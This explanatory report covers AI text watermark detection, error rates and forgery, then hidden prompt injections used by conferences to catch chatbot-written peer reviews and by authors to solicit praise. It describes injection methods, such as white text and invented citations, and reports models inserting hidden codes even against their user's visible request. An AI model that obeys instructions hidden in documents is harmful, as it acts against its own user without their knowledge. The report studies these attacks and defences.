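A detector that returns only yes or no helps an attacker a little with removing a watermark, because it shows when to stop editing, but it hardly helps with forging one. Scores for individual tokens are far more dangerous because they show exactly which words to change. A single score for the whole text reveals almost as much, because an attacker can change one word and see how the score moves.

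Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys, each used for about half of the tokens, and publishing a detector for only one. If no one has tampered with a text, the two keys should give similar scores. An attacker who uses the public detector mostly changes the public score, so a large difference suggests tampering. The company's private test combines both scores and then checks whether they differ too much.

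The check worked less well when the attacker knew about it. Using token scores from the public detector, the most successful version of the forgery attack fooled that detector in 99.9% of cases and the company's private tests in 44.7%. The public would therefore have accepted nearly every forgery and relied on the company to identify just over half. It seems better to give the public only yes-or-no answers and limit the number of queries. An attacker could still submit texts until one passed by chance, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate that would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

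So far, companies have restricted access to their detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview, and eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output for compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. OpenAI will first offer its text detector to approved researchers and specialist organisations, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*.

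Cryptography might eventually let companies open their detectors to everyone without helping forgers. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can check a mark but only the company can create one, and proposes a publicly verifiable scheme. Even then, a valid mark would show only that the text contains material the company authorised, and somebody could have altered the rest. Companies could also keep their detectors private and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they ran them correctly, without revealing the key. Such a proof would rule out a falsified result, but not an error caused by a badly calibrated detector.

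### The assurances that outsiders cannot check

When a watermark detector is private, outsiders have to rely on the company's word. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) examines what it would take to check Anthropic's main assurances about its watermark.

| Assurance | What would settle it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Readers cannot notice the watermark | Blind comparison of Claude's output with and without it | Google's own test on Gemini found no difference in preference |
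| It has no practical effect on quality | The same pairs of outputs, scored by an agreed method | Little or no effect on open models |
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Inspecting the text and counting tokens, which anyone can do | Confirmed |
| It does not identify anyone | An independent audit of the keys | None available to outsiders |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Editing tests with Anthropic's own detector | Consistent with tests of the published method |

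The assurance about identity is the hardest to check. A company could give every customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the matching key. The text would contain no account number, and no outside experiment could detect the arrangement. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but a whistleblower who uses Claude to edit a leaked memo has to rely on the company's assurance.

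Nemecek and colleagues also tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two open models. The watermark affected prose no more than generating the answer again with different random numbers did. For code, the share of correct programs was 3.1 percentage points lower with the watermark on one model and about the same on the other. Users' complaints about quality therefore look exaggerated, although the tests did not include Claude.

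They argue that suspicion was a predictable response to assurances nobody could test. Among other things, they ask companies to release matched outputs and a detector that reports its score, disclose their settings, and admit accredited auditors. Experiments by Milis and colleagues show that releasing scores to everyone would help forgers, so it is safer to limit access to accredited testers. The demand that would most help an accused person is for a way to dispute a result without relying on the company alone. At present, the company sets the threshold, decides who may run the test, and would judge any complaint about it.

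### What a positive or negative result means

A genuine detection indicates that the company's model probably processed at least part of the text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Someone may also have excerpted Claude's output or combined it with their own work. The detection does not show who supplied the ideas, who used the model or whether they broke a rule.

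A negative result is even weaker evidence. The text could still come from another company's model, and detectors miss many watermarked texts. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, a simple detector with a 1% false-positive rate found only 39% of watermarked 200-token passages. If a passage of that length had a 50% chance of carrying the watermark before the test, a negative result would lower that chance only to about 38%.

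### How many flags are wrong?

The chance that a flagged text is unmarked depends on both the false-positive rate and how common marked texts are, though people often mistake the false-positive rate for that chance.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. The detector finds 90% of marked texts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 900 texts and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about 91% of the flags are correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.01%, the expected number of wrong flags falls to 0.9. The table repeats the calculation for a collection with only ten marked texts.

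| Marked texts among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 99.9 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the stricter detector still finds 90% of marked texts. In practice it would find fewer, especially among short texts. If it found only half, the university would have 500 correct flags and 0.9 wrong ones in the first collection, which is still much better for the people whose texts it checks.

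On a large platform where few documents are watermarked, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, consider a million documents, one in 1,000 of them marked, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents would produce 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. That may be good enough for choosing which documents to examine further, but not for punishing anyone.

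Running several detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a teacher runs an unmarked essay through ten companies' detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance that at least one flags it is about 9.6%. A shared detector would have to account for this.

### When the stated error rate is wrong

All these calculations assume that the company's stated false-positive rate is accurate. Dao and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026. They ran each text detector with 1,000 random keys on human writing and other unmarked text, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%, and counted a key as bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5%.

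For red–green lists, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, around 10% of keys were bad on ordinary web text and on code, and up to about 15% on another collection. The average false-positive rate over all keys was below 1%, as expected in theory. Bad keys happen to favour phrases that are common in everyone's writing, so the detector flags human texts too often. With textGrain, at most 4.5% of keys were bad on any collection, though some keys had more than twice the intended false-positive rate. The researchers tested their own version of textGrain because OpenAI has not released its detector.

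The results for SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector were much worse. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so Dao and colleagues set each key's threshold using 10,000 passages of web text. The detector worked well on similar passages, but on Python code all 1,000 keys were bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked programs. Practically all keys were bad on about half of the 12 collections tested, and almost none were bad on the others. The detector also became less reliable as the tested text and the text used to set the threshold came from years further apart.

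A false-positive rate of one third makes a detection very weak evidence. A positive result multiplies the odds that a text is marked by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the university example, this is 0.9/0.01, or 90. For code, a positive result would multiply the odds by less than 3, even if the detector caught every marked program. Google and Anthropic have not said which detector they use or how they set its threshold, so their products may do better. Until they publish error rates for different kinds of text, readers can't assume that a rate measured on essays also holds for programs.

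For detectors that have a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a company can allow 0.5% for the chance of picking a bad key and 0.5% for false positives with a good one. It then sets the average false-positive rate over all keys to the product, 0.0025%. If more than 0.5% of keys had a false-positive rate above 0.5%, those keys alone would push the average over this limit. At the stricter threshold, no key was bad on any collection.

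This lowers the detection rate only slightly for long texts. With passages of 1,000 tokens, the rate fell from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max and stayed at 99.9% for textGrain. It falls more for short passages, where a company has to choose between missing marked texts and accusing innocent writers.

### Watermarks in court

US federal courts use the Daubert criteria to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Judges ask whether a method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) used these criteria and a US government guide to digital forensics to assess three watermarking schemes: the original red–green lists, a fixed green list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text.

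They concluded that all three schemes met the first two criteria, failed on error rates and standards, and had only partial acceptance. Before any editing, the detectors missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. Paraphrasing removed every detected red–green watermark and 98.3% of the detected SynthID-Text ones.

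These figures are weak evidence about the products. The texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the EU's Code of Practice begins to require a watermark. Each scheme had just 30 original texts, and the detectors found five to nine of them, so the paraphrase results come from many rewrites of those few texts.

Tamim and Khan also imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the disputed text in court and shows that the watermark has gone. This would not be a good argument, because removing a watermark does not show that the original detection was wrong. Since paraphrasing can remove a watermark, a negative result is weak evidence, but the reliability of a positive result depends on the risk of false positives and forgery.

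Their objection about error rates is stronger, and the larger study by Dao and colleagues supports it. An expert witness would need the false-positive rate for the company's actual key on texts of the same kind and length as the disputed one. Nemecek and colleagues report that no company has published how it calibrated its detector. Without that information, a court could treat a detection as a reason to investigate but should not let it decide a case.

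### An accused student or job applicant

Suppose the 10,000 texts in the university example are essays, and the rules forbid having AI write an essay but allow its use for translation and language help. If half of the marked essays come from permitted use, then of the 990 flagged students, 450 broke the rules, 450 followed them, and 90 handed in unmarked essays. More than half of the flagged students would be innocent, even though 91% of the flags correctly identified a watermark.

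A university that receives a positive result should therefore first ask what the student used the model for. It should also tell the student which company's detector it used and what the false-positive rate is for essays of that length. Drafts, the document's editing history and a conversation with the student about the argument are better evidence of who did the work. A style classifier would be a poor way to check the result for someone writing in a second language, because older classifiers were much more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers, as Dao and colleagues note.

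A job applicant should also ask which tool the employer used. Ordinary employers are not on Anthropic's list of eligible organisations, and the selected businesses that have access are supposed to check their own Claude output. An employer who claims to have found Claude's watermark in a cover letter may well have used a style classifier, which cannot test for the watermark.

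## How are hidden instructions used to mark AI-written text?

The owner of a document can hide an instruction in it, so that a model asked to write about the document leaves a recognisable trace in its answer. This use of indirect prompt injection needs no help from the model's maker, unlike the watermarks that AI companies add. Machine-learning conferences now use it to catch reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot and submit the chatbot's review as their own.

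A hidden instruction has no effect unless the model receives the paper, so its mark in a review is evidence that a model was given the paper, though not that the model wrote the whole review. A company's watermark can't provide this evidence. Claude's watermark, for example, also appears in a review that Claude only translated.

### A random phrase for each paper

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect AI-written reviews with a known error rate. For each paper, the review organisers pick a phrase at random from a long list. They add an instruction to the PDF, for example in white text on a white page, telling the model to include the phrase in its review. When the review arrives, they search it for the phrase.

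The table compares three kinds of phrase hidden in white text. The ranges cover the models tested, which date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Phrase | Possible phrases | AI reviews containing it | Still present after an AI paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation (a surname and a year) | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |
| Rare technical term, in quotation marks | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |
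| Fixed opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |

The invented citation worked best, appearing in 98.6% of reviews on average. It also survived rewording, probably because models tend to keep names when they paraphrase.

Drawing each paper's phrase at random protects honest reviewers. If the organisers used the same phrase for every paper, anyone who naturally wrote that way would be wrongly flagged repeatedly. With a random draw, if a human review contains k of the W phrases on the list, the chance that the paper's own phrase is among them is k/W, whatever the reviewer's style. If the organisers look for a citation only at the start of the review, k is at most 1, so the chance is at most one in 109,989.

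A conference tests thousands of reviews and wants to avoid wrongly flagging even one. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit this rate, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews and a total risk of 5%, each review may carry a risk of one in 200,000. Even the citation test's minimum risk, one in 109,989, is above that limit, so the conference couldn't flag any reviews.

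Rao and colleagues avoid this by adding up the actual risks. If k₁, k₂ and so on are the numbers of listed phrases in each human review, then:

P(at least one false flag) ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / W

Most reviews contain none of the phrases, so they add nothing to the sum. The 10,022 reviews from the 2021 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contain about 320 of the listed citations in total. Dividing that total by 109,989 gives a risk of about 0.3% for the whole conference. If the sum is too large, the method discards some reviews or phrases before checking which phrase belongs to which paper.

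To test this, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 marked AI reviews with 10,022 human-written reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. With the total risk of false flags capped at 1%, the citation test found all 100 AI reviews and flagged none of the others. The test for opening words found only six, because a list of 1,200 openings is too short for so many reviews.

The formula accounts only for false positives that occur by chance. A reviewer who finds the hidden instruction and quotes it in a complaint would also trigger the test, so someone has to read every flagged review.

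### Patterns and facts as marks

*In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the single phrase with a pattern that runs through the answer. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes its four versions. The instruction may ask the model to insert particular Unicode characters, favour words that begin with certain letters, favour words from a certain list, or begin successive sentences with letters that follow a chosen sequence. The instruction can be placed in a document, as in peer review, by someone with no access to the model. But rewriting the text can damage all four patterns because they depend on its exact wording or characters.

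*SemTrace* uses facts as marks. For each paper, it selects 24 true statements that reviews rarely mention and arranges them in 12 pairs. The hidden instruction tells the model to mention one statement from each pair, and the detector compares these choices with a code recorded for that paper. The detector could identify a choice for about 11 of the 12 pairs in marked reviews, compared with one or two in unmarked AI reviews. After the reviews were paraphrased, it still detected 68% of marked reviews for one set of papers and 92% for another.

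These results come from a single open model that had to follow a fixed review format. The statistical protection is also weaker than with random citations, because the code always picks six statements of each type, which allows only 924 codes. That is too few to protect thousands of reviewers by chance alone, so *SemTrace* has to assume that people seldom mention the chosen facts.

### ICML's 497 rejected papers

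ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions in 2026. It had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked each flagged review. The organisers put the probability of even one false flag at one in 10,000.

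ICML deleted the flagged reviews. Authors who submit papers also provide reviewers, and 398 of these reviewers had broken the rule. ICML therefore rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows this penalty regardless of a paper's merit. The penalty also affects co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

The true number of violations was probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to get around and that people knew about it for almost the entire review period. They expected it to catch only careless copying. At ICLR 2026, the detection company Pangram classified 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated, but that figure comes from a style classifier and a conference with different rules, so it can't be used to estimate how many violations ICML missed.

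NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, then adopted the same approach to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Several reviewers objected publicly, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The computer scientist Sören Auer argued that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had found a hidden instruction in a paper, assumed its authors had planted it, and at first recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation after seeing a hidden instruction in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked that they should not penalise the authors.

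Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same hidden instruction in all four papers she was reviewing for NeurIPS and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same in each, NeurIPS lost the protection of drawing them at random for each paper. The reported phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. *IntraGuard*, a 2026 study of such marks, used "In summary" and "Specifically" as a pair. The two appeared together in 0.05% of 90,034 ICLR reviews that carried no mark, which would be about 45 false flags.

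Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers gave it "overwhelming support". Shah is not a neutral judge, but the complaint that reviewers paste chatbot text without any effort is clearly widespread.

### Instructions planted by authors

Authors had already used hidden instructions for their own benefit. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) containing instructions, hidden in tiny or white type, for AI tools to give good ratings. Heise online's *Give only positive reviews* reports that those responsible defended the instructions as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, traces the idea to late 2024, when researchers described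 it to expose the danger.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that injected text could raise an AI reviewer's average score from 5.34 to 7.99. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested a hidden request for a positive review on 12 models and 898 papers. The request raised many low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, although its effect varied sharply between model families.

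In July 2025, ICML ruled that hiding an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is forbidden to take one. In the same statement, ICML accepts hidden instructions meant to detect AI reviews. It found a handful of accepted papers with instructions seeking praise but let them stand because the conference was about a week away. ICLR 2026's policy also treats hidden instructions to language models as misconduct. Many publishers ban AI from peer review, so an author's hidden instruction should have no effect on reviewers who follow the rules.

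Some authors learned of the prohibition only when it was applied to them. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a conference that rejected an author's paper for "scientific misconduct" although its policies did not explicitly forbid hidden instructions. ICML's reviewers in 2026 had much clearer notice because they had agreed to the rule in advance.

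### Better security, fewer marks

A conference's mark works only if the chatbot follows instructions that its user can't see. Prompt injections that steal email exploit the same weakness. A company that removes invisible text from uploaded files, or trains its model to ignore instructions in them, therefore disables both the attack and the mark.

In *IntraGuard*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of hiding instructions in papers so that chatbots would include certain phrases in their responses. They uploaded the marked papers to five chatbots between January and March 2026. On ChatGPT, the average success rate fell from 57% with GPT-5.1 to 39% with GPT-5.2, which often flagged the hidden text as malicious. The success rate of their own best method fell from 100% to 42%, but still averaged 84% across all five chatbots.

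A method based on the work of Rao and colleagues had an average success rate of only 16%. It never worked on Kimi or Doubao, two Chinese chatbots that discard fully transparent text. ICML reported success rates above 80% for most models in its own tests. Its technique was somewhat different and is still unpublished, so the 16% is not an estimate of what ICML achieved. The gap does show that success depends heavily on how a chatbot reads a PDF.

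In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) tested newer models with classroom assignments containing a hidden instruction to remind the student to work honestly and to end the response with a fixed code. In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each included the code in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, probably because OpenAI removes the invisible characters before they reach the model. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and did not follow them.

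Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually added the code even when the visible request prohibited extra lines. This helps teachers identify AI-written work, but it also suggests that these models could follow harmful instructions hidden in text from strangers.

A student who pastes in an assignment sends the hidden instruction as part of their own message, while a peer reviewer who uploads a paper sends it in a file. Models learn to give more weight to instructions in a user's message than to those in a file. Training models to resist instructions in files should therefore weaken the marks in conference papers more than those in classroom assignments. Removing invisible text before it reaches the model prevents both kinds of mark from working.

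As models improve, the method catches a smaller share of the reviewers who submit chatbot reviews, for example 16% instead of 80%. Whether these reviewers are punished therefore depends increasingly on which chatbot they chose. The risk of a false flag stays the same because it depends on the random draw.

AI companies can't easily make an exception for conferences' hidden instructions, because an attacker could copy the wording and the model couldn't distinguish the copy from the original. The chatbot would have to verify a digital signature on the file. If it could do that, the conference could openly ask it to refuse to write the review and wouldn't need a hidden instruction.

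### Do consent and disclosure make the difference?

ICML distinguishes its hidden instructions from those of authors by their purpose. Authors use them to change the verdict in their favour, while the conference uses its own only to elicit two harmless phrases. The conference also runs the review process, and its Policy A reviewers had promised not to use a language model. The authors' excuse that they were exposing lazy reviewers is weaker, because they could have done so by asking for a neutral phrase instead of praise.

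One argument against the method is that agreeing to a rule doesn't mean agreeing to be secretly tested on it. The method also affects people who never agreed to the rule, such as authors whose papers carry an instruction they didn't write. Auer's mistaken rejection shows that this can harm them.

Disclosure answers part of this objection. Aiersilan and colleagues recommend that teachers announce the policy in advance, use instructions that would help an honest student, and treat a match as a reason to talk with the student. They write that ICML disclosed its marks beforehand, but ICML itself said only that the method was publicly known for most of the review period.

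But disclosure makes the marks easier to defeat. When Aiersilan and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in the pasted assignment, the code appeared in at most one trial per model. For this reason, NeurIPS declined to discuss its instructions in detail. ICML's 795 flagged reviews show that a publicly known mark can still catch careless people, so secrecy seems hard to justify where the penalty is severe.

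Consent and disclosure make ICML's use of hidden instructions far more defensible than the authors', but they don't give a chatbot a reason to obey, because the model can't see an agreement between a conference and a reviewer. The reviewer is the chatbot's user, and the hidden text makes the chatbot act against that user without telling them. Claude Opus 5 reported the instruction instead of following it, which is the right response for a product that also reads people's email, even if it sometimes alerts a reviewer who is cheating.
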